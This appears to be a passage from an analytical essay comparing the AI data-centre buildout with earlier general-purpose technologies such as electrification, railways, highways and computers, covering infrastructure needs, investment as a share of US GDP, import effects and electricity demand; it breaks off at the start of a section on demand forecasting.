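An electrified factory didn't need an electricity grid, and many early ones generated their own power. The table covers American factories. Its first column comes mostly from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, and its second is calculated from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*.

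| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Share of motor capacity run on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | – |
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1904 | 11% | 28% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% |
| 1939 | 86% | 64% |

As factories electrified, they at first depended more on their own generators. In 1899, most of their generating capacity was hydroelectric, which was practical only near falling water. In 1909, 71% of it used steam, so factories were burning coal to make electricity instead of using steam engines to turn shafts directly.

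The balance changed after 1909, when the power companies' generators got much bigger. A large steam turbine produced electricity more cheaply than a small one, and alternating current could travel a long way without much loss, so one power station could serve a whole region. American utilities had 1.2 GW of generating capacity in 1902, 5.2 GW in 1912 and 29.8 GW in 1929. The companies were mostly private, and from 1907 states began to give them regional monopolies and regulate their prices. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that state regulation freed utilities from town governments and helped holding companies attract the investment they needed to connect local systems.

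The utilities also had to find customers for this electricity. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to plan and install them for free. Owners of new factories were easier to persuade than owners of old ones, who didn't want to scrap generators that still worked. Small firms often had no generator to scrap. Many had rented space in buildings where the landlord supplied power from a turning shaft, and the grid let them buy electricity for the first time.

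Factories kept generating their own power. The capacity of the motors they ran on it quadrupled between 1909 and 1929 and was higher still in 1962, though purchased electricity grew faster. The grid made electric power cheaper and available to far more firms, but decades of factory use had shown that the technology could work without it.

### Why the gains came in the 1920s

According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about thirty years of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. The price of electricity from utilities had fallen substantially in real terms after 1914–1917, and good conditions for investment encouraged companies to build factories designed for electric motors.

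Until then, most companies had sensible reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and few machines were sold ready for use with a motor. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for motors.

Labour was the other part of the explanation. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think these changes and electrification reinforced each other. If so, some of the productivity boom that people credit to electricity came from immigration policy, and the forty-year delay was not inevitable.

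The evidence linking the boom to individual motors is also indirect. Nobody collected figures on how many factories had a motor on each machine. Devine infers that individual motors became standard only after the war, based on engineering debates, the design of machine tools, the growth of utilities and the falling average size of motors. But David and Wright find that industries which electrified more used their capital more productively, and that this relationship grew stronger during the 1920s. Electrification probably still explains a good part of the boom, but it is hard to say how much.

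The last stage of electrification saved capital in factories. Output per unit of capital in American manufacturing had fallen by half between 1879 and 1919, but it rose by about 50% in the next ten years. While utilities were spending heavily, their customers needed less equipment and fewer buildings for each unit of output. A technology can therefore require huge investment from its suppliers without making the rest of the economy more capital-intensive.

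Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that countries needed engineers and an electrical industry, as well as power stations, to make full use of electricity. Russia pioneered the use of electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904, but its armed forces then fell behind in using electrical equipment. Until 1930, the country produced less electricity per person than Britain had in 1910. Russia was short of both electricity and skills, so the effects of the two shortages are difficult to separate.

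### Motor vehicles

The first motorists drove on roads meant for horses. They could buy petrol in cans from shops, because refineries already produced it as a by-product of making kerosene for lamps. Oil companies and small businesses later built filling stations one at a time as the number of drivers grew. Cars therefore needed much less new infrastructure than trains before anyone could use them.

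Good roads came later, and governments built them. In 1916, the American federal government began helping states pay for roads. Oregon introduced a petrol tax in 1919, and every other state had one within about ten years. In 1956, Congress approved some 41,000 miles of interstate highways and agreed to pay 90% of the cost, mostly from fuel taxes. By then most American families had owned cars for nearly thirty years. Builders finished the last originally planned sections in the early 1990s.

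The interstates' effect on productivity is hard to measure, because a fast-growing country can also afford more roads. In a 1999 paper, the economist John Fernald addressed this problem by comparing industries. If roads raise productivity, industries that use a lot of vehicles should gain most when governments build roads quickly, and lose most when construction slows. US industries followed this pattern before and after 1973, so it is unlikely that growth was simply paying for the roads.

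Fernald concluded that the interstates gave productivity a large, one-time boost. A second highway between two cities saves lorries far less time than the first. British railways seem to have followed a similar pattern, adding much less to growth once the main network was in place. Past returns on a network are therefore a poor guide to the returns from extending it.

Users had to change a lot to get the full benefit of motor vehicles. Businesses could move away from railway stations and ports, shops could serve customers from a much wider area, and families could live far from work. Many of these changes depended on roads, but the need for those roads became clear only after people had cars.

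### Computers and the internet

A company's first computer was usually a mainframe, a large machine with its own air-conditioned room and technical staff. By the 1990s, secretaries and shipping clerks had computers on their desks. According to David, computers and related office machines supplied less than 2% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and more than 18% in 1992.

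Computers and computer networks required very little new electricity supply. A desktop computer used about as much power as a couple of light bulbs and ran on the wiring that offices already had. Around 2000, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all the office and network equipment in the United States used about 2% of the country's electricity. Computer networks also began on existing infrastructure. Most people who went online in the 1990s used a modem, which turned data into sounds that an ordinary telephone line could carry. Faster connections often used the same telephone wires or television cables.

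Computer networks needed new infrastructure as traffic grew. Telecom companies laid large amounts of optical fibre in the 1990s, and many went bankrupt soon afterwards. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, points out that much of this fibre is still in use and helped the internet economy grow. Private companies paid for the fibre, and their customers paid for bandwidth without handing over a share of what they earned from using it.

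The bigger difficulty was changing how people worked. David argues that firms tended to use personal computers for whatever was easiest to organise, such as producing better-looking documents, without changing how work was structured. Writing a letter now involved company templates, file backups and technical support, and in some offices it may have taken as long as before. Because the same machine could do almost anything, software companies had less reason to make tools for particular jobs. David thinks this made the computer less useful to teams, but admits that nobody had the figures to show whether another course would have been better.

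David's comparison of computers with electricity proved reasonably accurate. In January 2000, when many economists still doubted that computers would ever raise productivity much, he expected productivity growth to recover if firms reorganised and trained their staff. Productivity did grow rapidly from 1995 to 2004, although this boom was much shorter than the one that began with electrification.

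### The cases compared

| | What people had to build | How long it took | Energy | Who owned and paid | What users changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stationary steam engines** | Engines and boilers; coal came by existing canals | About 60 years to equal water power in Britain | Coal burned on the spot | Mill and mine owners | Little at first |
| **Railways** | Track, bridges, stations | About 20 years for Britain's main routes | Coal carried by the train | Mostly private companies, with some public land in the US | Made more and sold it farther away |
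| **Electricity** | Power stations, lines, motors | About 45 years to reach 78% of US factory power | Falling water, then mainly coal | Factories, then mostly private, regulated utilities | Factory layout, buildings and machines |
| **Motor vehicles** | Filling stations, then better roads | About 30 years for most US families to own a car; about 35 to build the interstates | Petrol, at first a by-product | Private fuel supply; public roads paid for largely by fuel taxes | Where people lived, worked and shopped |
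| **Computers and the internet** | Computers, then fibre | About 40 years from mainframes to mass internet use | The existing grid | Users bought computers; telecom companies built networks | Office routines and skills |

Railways and electricity needed very large investment in infrastructure, but stationary steam engines and computers before the internet did not. Motor vehicles could spread a long way before governments built modern highways. Important technologies therefore often need heavy infrastructure, but not always. Nearly all of them took decades to spread, whether or not they needed a network, so building infrastructure can't have been the only thing that slowed them.

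### Infrastructure to run on and infrastructure to spread

Infrastructure can be necessary for a technology to work at all, or it can spread the technology's use. A train cannot move without track. An electric motor can run on a factory's own generator, but a grid makes motors cheaper to use and available to more people. Interstate highways and fibre were mostly like the grid, because people already had cars and computers when these networks were being built.

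This distinction affects when the infrastructure must be paid for. Investors in a railway must build most of a line before they sell a ticket, and they may misjudge how many people want to travel. Infrastructure that spreads a technology can be built as demand grows, as filling stations were, although utilities and telecom companies often chose to build ahead of demand.

AI needs a lot of the first kind. Developers need a very large number of chips in a data centre to train a leading model, and more chips as more people use it. The amount also depends on how capable a model people want, since a smaller one can run on a laptop. AI needs much less of the second kind, because most of its customers already have a phone or a computer and an internet connection. The personal computer was almost the reverse, because it needed little to run on but later relied on new networks to reach its full value.

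Grid connections are harder to classify. A data centre can generate its own electricity, as many factories did in 1909, so it doesn't strictly need the grid. But the factories' history suggests that companies may generate power on site only until utilities catch up. On-site generation could also last, since factories kept their generators long after they began buying most of their electricity.

Data centres are more like power stations than roads. A road network eventually connects every place worth connecting, and after that another road adds little. Demand for electricity kept growing, and American utilities had more than three times as much capacity in 1954 as in 1929. If demand for AI also keeps growing, Fernald's finding of a single large gain from roads may not apply to it.

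The chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than earlier infrastructure. Kshirsagar gives them a useful life of one to three years, compared with decades for railway track and forty to fifty years for power stations. Even if chips last twice that long, their owners will have to replace them many times during the life of one power station. Unless AI companies come to need fewer chips for the same work, they cannot expect their heaviest spending to end, as railway companies could once the track was laid.

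### The limits of a few chosen cases

Every technology in the table succeeded, and economists chose most of them as examples for that reason. Finding out whether heavy infrastructure is typical of general-purpose technologies would also require studying failed technologies and successful ones with narrower uses. Canals and oil pipelines, for instance, required extensive construction, but few people call them general-purpose technologies.

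The result also depends on how people classify the cases. Railways are the best example of a technology that needed a network, but they do only one thing and count as general-purpose only under a definition like that of Bekar and colleagues. Someone who treats railways as a use of steam will conclude that steam was used for sixty years without a network and then needed one. David and Wright worry that the growing list of general-purpose technologies stretches the concept too far, and suggest that some entries are parts of others.

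The cases are not independent. The internet needed electricity and telephone lines, and telecom companies laid much of their fibre beside railway tracks. Later technologies may look cheap partly because somebody had already paid for the earlier ones. The evidence on steam is mainly British and most of the rest is American, so apparent differences between the technologies could also be differences between the countries.

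People often use these histories to predict when AI will bring economic benefits, and continuing the series would suggest a delay of only ten or fifteen years, but the result depends on which invention the count starts from. Crafts puts the delay at about eighty years for steam, counting from Watt, and forty for electricity. Counting from the working steam engine Thomas Newcomen built in 1712 makes the delay for steam nearly 140 years. The computer boom began 24 years after the first microprocessor.

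## Investment in AI compared with earlier booms as a share of the economy

As a share of GDP, the AI buildout is on the same scale as the railways, power lines and roads of earlier generations. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), an economist at Columbia Business School, gives the most detailed comparison in *Financing the AI Buildout*. He estimates that the United States will invest an average of 3.63% of GDP a year in data centres, their power supply and their computing equipment from 2025 to 2032. By his figures, that is a larger share than in any earlier American infrastructure boom. His estimate starts with the cost of a single data-centre campus.

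### The cost of one campus

The campus draws 200 MW, about as much electricity as 170,000 American homes. It costs $8.2 billion, or about $41 billion per gigawatt. Computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion, more than two-thirds of the total. The building and its cooling and electrical systems cost $2.2 billion, and substations and other power infrastructure cost $0.4 billion.

The power supply limits how many chips the campus can hold. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the 200 MW, which leaves about 167 MW for computing. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws about 142 kW, so there is enough power for about 1,170 racks. At $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, which leaves $0.9 billion for networking, storage and the like.

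In a draft from March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh had reached the same $5.6 billion differently, by assuming that 70% of the capacity would go to AI chips at $40 million per megawatt. The two results match a little too closely to count as independent confirmation. But the total looks reasonable compared with OpenAI's Stargate programme, which works out at $50 billion per gigawatt.

### From 2.8% of GDP to 3.6%

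The March draft put the buildout at 2.8% of GDP a year. Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied $41 billion per gigawatt by 200 GW, the most that announced and planned projects might add by 2032, and got $8.2 trillion. He spread this over eight years and assumed that GDP would grow by 5% a year, including inflation. At that rate, GDP of about $30.5 trillion in the first year would add up to about $291 trillion over the eight years, and $8.2 trillion is 2.8% of that.

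By September the total had risen to $10.3 trillion, even though Van Nieuwerburgh expected companies to complete only 183 GW by 2032. At 2025 prices, 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. He now assumes the cost per gigawatt rises by 4% a year, which would bring that cost to $8.6 trillion if construction were spread evenly. Most of the remaining $1.7 trillion would be spent by 2032 on another 117 GW that would open later. The larger total accounts for nearly all of the increase in AI's share of GDP.

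The share depends little on economic growth. In an October interview for Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh said that even a remarkable boom, with real growth of 4% a year, would lower it only to about 3%. The share depends much more on how much companies build and what they pay. The September estimate already assumes that developers will never finish 227 GW of projects, or 43% of the pipeline. If the cost per gigawatt stayed flat instead of rising, the share would be about 3.1%.

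The interviewer asked why the cost of a campus doesn't fall as computing gets cheaper. Van Nieuwerburgh replied that he measures a campus by its megawatts rather than by the calculations it can perform. Better chips do more with each watt, but the newest racks keep getting more expensive, and people use more computing when it costs less. This has been true so far, but expecting it to continue requires assumptions about customer demand as much as about chips.

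### The earlier booms

Van Nieuwerburgh also revised most of the historical figures between March and the autumn. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) gives the new ones for railways and telecoms. The others are from the Brookings interview. 许 published a Chinese transcript of the interview in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*.

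| Average annual investment, % of US GDP | March 2026 | September–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 2.4 (1865–1890) | 2.24 (1870–1890) |
| Interstate highways | 1.6 (1956–1973) | 1.1 |
| Electrification | 1.1 (1905–1925) | 0.5 |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8 (1996–2003) | 1.10 (1996–2003) |
| Canals | – | 0.66 |
| AI (projected, 2025–2032) | 2.8 | 3.63 |

AI and railways kept their places at the top in the revised estimates, but everything below them changed. The estimate for electrification fell by more than half, while telecoms rose from last place to a tie with highways. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that the historical estimates do not all use the same definitions and that he wasn't aiming for false precision. After revisions this large, it seems safest to treat the smaller figures as uncertain by a factor of two.

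The figure for electrification matters most for the claim about general-purpose technologies, and it is one of the least certain. AI would take about three times electrification's share of GDP if the older, higher figure is right, and seven times if the newer, lower one is. The figure depends heavily on whether it includes the motors and wiring that factories bought. But even the higher figure is less than half of the railways' share, and the lower one puts electrification below canals, which few people call a general-purpose technology. How much a country spends on building a technology is therefore a poor guide to how general or important it is.

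### A forecast against finished booms

Most of the AI figure is projected spending, whereas the figures for railways, highways and telecoms are for money already spent. AI's share would fall to the railways' 2.24% if the total came in 38% lower, at about $6.4 trillion. That equals eight years of spending at $800 billion a year, roughly what the largest American technology companies are spending worldwide in 2026. AI could therefore lose first place if spending simply stopped growing, even without a crash.

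The periods compared also differ in length. American railway companies invested an average of 2.24% of GDP a year for about twenty years, which adds up to the equivalent of 45% of one year's GDP. AI companies would invest the equivalent of 29% in eight years. The shorter period favours AI when annual averages are compared, because it leaves out any slow years that come later, whereas the railway average includes some. Van Nieuwerburgh said in the interview that railway investment exceeded 4% of GDP in some years, so a Columbia Business School article about the March draft was wrong to call 2.8% "larger than the railroad boom at its peak".

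### Why the railway estimates disagree

The White House's economists, citing a paper by Hausman, Pereira and Pereira, put the peak of American railway investment at only 2.6% of GDP, in 1854. Tripletao, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes results for the 1830s, 1840s and 1850s from what is probably the same paper. If the data end there, 1854 was the peak of railway building before the Civil War, and both figures could be right.

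The quoted passage also includes a figure for 1848 to 1854, when railway investment "contributed to 4.31% of GDP". This figure includes the effect of investment from earlier years, so it seems to measure how much the railways added to the economy rather than how much companies spent on them. Treating it as spending would make the 1850s boom look far larger than it was.

The commenter was looking for the source of a still higher claim, that railway spending had peaked at about 20% of American GDP. From Poverty to Progress' *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI* gives "perhaps 10–20 percent of GDP in some peak years", in the same sentence as the railways' share of private investment. The highest claims probably come from confusing these two shares. If a country invests 20% of its GDP and a fifth of that goes to railways, then railways take 20% of investment but only 4% of GDP. A figure of 5% or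 6% would be more believable for a single year, but it would be more than double Van Nieuwerburgh's average for the boom.

People also confuse railway booms in different countries. In *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*, Roeloffs (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TS Lombard that AI investment will surpass the "Railway Mania" of America's late-nineteenth-century Gilded Age. That name usually refers to a British boom of the 1840s, which was larger as a share of a smaller economy.

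### Buildings and power without the chips

Van Nieuwerburgh's AI figure includes the machines inside the data centres, but the railway figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, which he admits makes it somewhat too low. Buildings and power account for $2.6 billion of the $8.2 billion campus, or 32%. Excluding the machines from the AI figure as well would reduce it from 3.63% of GDP to about 1.15%.

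That is about half of the railways' share and close to the revised figures for highways and telecoms. It is more than twice the revised figure for electrification, but close to the one in the March draft. The same calculation using only March figures gives 0.9% for AI and 1.1% for electrification. So whether AI's buildings and power supply are a bigger undertaking than electrification depends on which draft is right.

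The opposite adjustment would be to add trains to the railway figure. To match AI's projected 3.63%, the trains would need to have cost 62% as much as everything already counted, including track, bridges and stations. That seems too high, so AI would probably still come first if the projection were correct. Including machines on both sides is better in one respect, because a data centre needs chips just as a railway needs trains. But it also means that AI's lead over the railways comes from equipment with a short life.

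### Gross and net investment

These figures all measure gross investment, which is total spending on new capital. Net investment subtracts the value that capital loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete, so it measures how much a country adds to what it owns. A country that buys $100 of computers and scraps $80 of old ones has gross investment of $100 and net investment of $20.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters for AI. Suppose that computing equipment lasts five years and that buildings, power systems and railways last forty, and that all of them lose value evenly. Suppose also that spending is the same share of GDP each year, for eight years in the case of AI and twenty for railways. Ignoring economic growth and the capital that existed beforehand, the annual averages are:

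| % of GDP a year | Gross investment | Loss of value | Net investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing equipment | 2.48 | 1.70 | 0.78 |
| AI buildings and power | 1.15 | 0.12 | 1.03 |
| **AI total** | **3.63** | **1.82** | **1.81** |
| **Railways** | **2.24** | **0.56** | **1.68** |

As a share of GDP, AI's gross investment is 62% higher than that of railways, but its net investment is only about 8% higher. The net figure depends on how long the equipment lasts. If it lasts three years, AI's net investment falls to about 1.5% of GDP, below that of railways. If it lasts eight years, the figure rises to about 2.3%. Nobody knows yet how long the current generation of AI chips will last, because they are too new for many to have worn out.

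The costing also leaves out replacements for short-lived equipment. At 2025 prices, 183 GW of data centres would contain about $5.1 trillion of computing equipment. Replacing a fifth of it every year would cost about $1 trillion, or nearly 3% of GDP in 2032 if the economy grows by about 2% a year in real terms. Owners might keep chips for longer, or need fewer new ones for the same work. Otherwise, replacing equipment would take a larger share of GDP than building the railways did.

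Net figures can mislead too. Kotlikoff (2026), in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, writes that AI is on track to make up more than half of American net domestic investment by 2028 and two-thirds by 2030. These shares depend heavily on whether the AI spending is also net. Suppose a country invests 20% of GDP, and investment worth 15% of GDP replaces worn-out capital, leaving net investment of 5%. Gross AI spending of 3% of GDP would equal 60% of net investment. If half of that spending only offsets the AI equipment's own loss of value, AI's share of net investment is 30%.

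### What companies have spent so far

No official statistic measures AI investment. The US Census Bureau publishes spending on data-centre construction, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, publishes investment in computers, including ordinary office machines. To isolate AI investment, researchers project the trend from before the AI boom and attribute any spending above it to AI.

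The research organisation Epoch AI does this with the trend in computer investment from 2015 to 2022, then adds data-centre construction and its own estimate for networking. The official figures for communications equipment also include telephone networks, so Epoch AI works from the sales of a few suppliers instead. It put the worldwide market for data-centre Ethernet switches at about $36 billion a year in late 2025 and assigned 70% of that, around $25 billion, to the United States. That is less than 0.1% of GDP, so even a large error in the networking estimate would hardly change the total.

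The method depends heavily on the trend. If companies are buying fewer office computers in order to afford AI, the calculation will understate AI spending. It will overstate AI spending if companies would have bought more computers than the trend predicts even without AI. But Epoch AI found that the increase in computer investment since mid-2023 closely follows imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers, which is good evidence that most of the increase is AI spending.

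In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) puts American spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and he expected the gap to reach 1.6% by the end of the year.

Company accounts give different figures because they cover spending worldwide. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from roughly $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projected that it would pass $800 billion in 2026. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, warn that such figures include spending unrelated to AI and increasingly leave out data centres that the companies lease. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts spending on computing clusters in 2026 at $670 billion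 for the largest American technology companies and almost $1 trillion worldwide.

| What is counted, 2026 | Amount a year | Share of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies' capital expenditure, worldwide | Over $800bn | About 2.4% | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Computing clusters built by the largest US technology companies | $670bn | About 2% | Carnegie Endowment |
| AI spending in the US, forecast by TS Lombard | Over $640bn | About 2% | Roeloffs |
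| All data centres, computers and communications equipment in the US | $840bn | About 2.5% | Furman |
| The part of that above the 2015–2022 trend | About $440bn | 1.3% | Furman |

The $800 billion and $840 billion figures are close mostly by coincidence, because the $800 billion includes data centres in other countries and the $840 billion includes American office computers. If about 70% of the five companies' spending is in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes for networking, their American spending is $560 billion, or 1.7% of GDP. This is much closer to Furman's figure for spending above the trend.

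American AI investment in 2026 is therefore probably between 1.3% and 2% of GDP, which is larger than the telecoms boom was on average and smaller than the railway boom. Even if we count all of Furman's 2.5% for both 2025 and 2026, which is generous, investment would have to average 4% over the remaining six years for the eight-year average to reach 3.63%. That is as high as some of the railways' best years, and companies would also need to find the electricity and the money.

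Rising prices account for some of the spending. Carollo and colleagues report higher prices for data centre inputs such as memory chips. If memory doubles in price, AI's share of GDP rises even if companies install no more servers. Over longer periods, the share understates growth in computing capacity, because a dollar buys far more computing than it used to. The share of GDP therefore measures how much of its income a country devotes to AI, but is a poor measure of the computing capacity it gets.

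### Why so little of it adds to GDP

A country can spend 2.5% of its GDP on something and import most of it. GDP measures what a country produces, so it counts investment and subtracts imports. If an American company buys $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP doesn't change. If it spends $100 million on a building, including $10 million on imported materials, GDP rises by $90 million.

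Most of the money is spent on equipment, most of which is imported. Furman assumes that the United States imports about 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction, or 75% overall. The extra investment is worth 1.3% of GDP, so imports account for about 1 percentage point and American production for about 0.3 points.

Furman then puts the extra investment into FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting. In the model, people who earn money from the buildout spend some of it, which raises GDP further. But the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to hold down inflation, which discourages house building and other investment. These effects roughly cancel out. GDP in the third quarter of 2026 is about 0.3% higher than without the boom, and the unemployment rate is about 0.1 percentage points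 lower.

Furman stresses that this model is not definitive. It leaves out any productivity gains from AI. The trade figures suggest the import share could be higher than 75%, which would make the effect even smaller. The rise in share prices that came with the boom also makes households richer and more willing to spend, and including this doubles the effect on GDP to about 0.6%.

The 2026 estimate comes closer than Furman's calculation a year earlier to showing what would have happened without the boom. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his finding that American GDP would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. The two results seem to contradict each other, but the earlier calculation shows which kinds of spending grew. It removed the investment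 from GDP without removing the imports that came with it or allowing for lower interest rates to encourage other spending. The White House's figure of 1.3% for the same half-year also measures investment's direct contribution, so it has some of the same problems.

Imports reduced the contribution of AI spending to GDP growth in 2026. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending, including software, added 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. That estimate already subtracts 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures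 and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added.

AI requires as much capital when its chips are imported, because companies still have to pay for them. But the import figures weaken the argument that the buildout is an industrial revolution in the United States, because much of the manufacturing is happening in Asia.

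Other American investment has been shrinking. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, by Furman's figures. After adjusting for construction costs, spending over the past year fell 22% on new factories and 13% on offices and warehouses. Higher interest rates caused by the AI boom may explain some of the decline, but it is hard to say how much. If AI is like electricity, its customers will eventually have to rebuild their workplaces around it, but the construction figures show no sign of that yet.

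## Electricity demand from AI: measured use and projections

Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2025, an average of 55 GW and 17% more than in 2024. The 485 TWh figure comes from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of work by the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics and forecasts. The total is an estimate, like almost every other figure for AI's electricity use, because few companies publish how much each of their data centres uses.

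### Shares of world and American electricity

The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* puts world electricity use in 2025 at about 28,200 TWh, which makes the data centres' share 1.7%. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives a later estimate of 28,600 TWh, which results in the same share. The IEA has also published a share of 1.5% for 2025, but this looks like the 2024 share. Data centres' use grew by 70 TWh in 2025, so they used 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of that year's world total, which was about 3% smaller than in 2025.

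The American share is higher and less certain. Ground News' *Data Centers Drove Half of U.S. Power Demand Growth in 2025* carries a report, citing the IEA, that puts it at about 7%, up from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of 4.4% for 2023. The two figures are hard to reconcile. The United States uses roughly 4,200 TWh a year, so a rise from 4.4% to 7% would mean about 120 TWh more in two years. Only about 42 TWh of that came in 2025, which leaves at least 75 TWh for 2024, more than data centres worldwide added in 2025. Differences in method probably explain part of the jump, and the true share could be between 5% and 7%.

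Data centres account for a much larger share of the growth in American electricity use than of the total. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes around half of the country's increase in 2025 to them. Total use rose by about 2%, or 84 TWh, and half of that is the 42 TWh mentioned above. A cold winter also contributed to the increase. Worldwide, data centres accounted for 70 TWh of the roughly 800 TWh increase, or 9%. Transport added slightly more, because of electric vehicles. China accounted for 58% of the world's increase across all uses.

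Much of what data centres do, such as streaming video and processing payments, is not AI. The IEA estimates that electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, and this growth rate is enough for a rough estimate of the amount. If these sites used A terawatt-hours in 2024 and all other data centres grew at a rate g, then

0.5 × A + g × (415 − A) = 70.

AI-focused data centres used about 164 TWh in 2025 if electricity use at other data centres grew by 5%, or about 107 TWh if it grew by 10%. They therefore probably used between a fifth and a third of all data-centre electricity, or about half of one per cent of the world's electricity. This estimate excludes the AI models that run in ordinary data centres.

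### Estimating what companies don't disclose

Researchers usually start with the equipment. They estimate how many servers of each type manufacturers have sold, how many are still running, and how much power each draws on average. Then they allow for cooling and other overheads by multiplying by the ratio of a site's total power to the power that reaches its computers:

electricity use = number of servers × average power × hours × overhead ratio

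For Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW campus, this gives 1.75 TWh a year if the racks run at full power and 1.05 TWh if they draw 60% of their rating on average. Sales records can't show which figure is closer to actual use. The IEA reports that the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, so even a meter reading at one moment would be a poor guide to the average. The errors also multiply, so a researcher who overestimates the number of servers, their average power and the overhead ratio by 10% each gets a result that is 33% too high.

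Other evidence can narrow the range. Some large technology companies publish their total electricity use, although the total combines AI with their other operations. The IEA tracks construction by satellite and found that the capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI had more than tripled in 18 months. Satellite images are good evidence that a site exists and is growing, but not of how heavily its chips are used.

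The American government has only recently separated data-centre servers from other office computing in its long-term energy model. OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026) explains that the model assumes servers draw the same power at every hour of the day. This assumption is reasonable for thousands of data centres combined, even if demand at any one of them fluctuates.

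### Growth in electricity use since 1900

American electricity use has grown far faster in the past than it is growing now.

| Period | Growth in US electricity use, % a year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1901–1932 (generation by utilities) | About 12 | 6 |
| 1950–1973 | 8 | 9 |
| 1973–2005 | 2.4 | 29 |
| 2005–2019 | 0.1 | About 700 |
| 2020–2025 | 1.7 | 41 |
| 2026–2030 (forecast) | Close to 2 | 35 |

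The growth rates for 2005–2019 and 2020–2025 are from the US Energy Information Administration, EIA (2026), which names data centres as the driver of recent growth. The forecast is from the IEA, and the rates for 1950 to 2005 are calculated from official figures for electricity sales. The series don't measure exactly the same thing. In the early decades, for example, factories were switching from their own generators to the grid, so utilities' sales grew faster than electricity use. The rate since 2020 is also slightly inflated because the pandemic reduced electricity use that year. An extract from the government's *Annual Energy Outlook*, in REGlobal's *US energy outlook EIA report*, gives 2.1% a year for the last five years. These differences are too small to change the overall pattern.

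For most of the twentieth century, Americans kept finding new uses for electricity. Koomey's *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP* shows that electricity use grew faster than the economy until 1973, then at about the same rate until the mid-1990s. Visualizing Energy's *United States electricity history in four charts* shows that end use of electricity rose more than a hundredfold between 1920 and 2021. Growth averaged about 4.7% a year, more than twice the present rate, even though the period includes the Depression and the years of flat use after 2005.

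The years of flat electricity demand were unusual. The IEA attributes flat demand across the advanced economies to more efficient equipment and changes in industry. Data centres were already growing, but they were too small to affect the total much. In *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*, the Center on Global Energy Policy calculates that American electricity use grew by only 0.5% a year from 2005 to 2025, while GDP (apparently including inflation) grew by 4.4%.

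The present growth rate of US electricity demand is high only compared with the long lull before it, but the increase is more impressive in terawatt-hours. The IEA expects demand to grow by more than 420 TWh between 2025 and 2030, or more than 84 TWh a year. US electricity sales rose from about 290 TWh in 1950 to 1,710 TWh in 1973, an average of 62 TWh a year, and by about 95 TWh a year after 1965. American utilities may therefore have to add about as much supply each year as they did at the height of the postwar boom. The economy supporting this expansion is much larger now, but utilities and their suppliers have little recent experience of building at this pace. Worldwide orders for gas turbines jumped 70% in 2025, which the IEA says has exposed bottlenecks in the supply of energy equipment.

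Data centres account for about half of the expected increase in American electricity demand, and some of that half is for ordinary computing rather than AI. Without data centres, electricity use would still grow by about 1% a year because of air conditioning, electric vehicles and new factories. Growth is also very uneven across the country. In 2025 the EIA forecast that demand on the main Texas grid would rise by 11% a year, close to the national growth rate during electrification.

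### How forecasters project demand

Forecasters rely on chip shipments, lists of planned sites and requests to utilities, and each of these tends to mislead in its own way.

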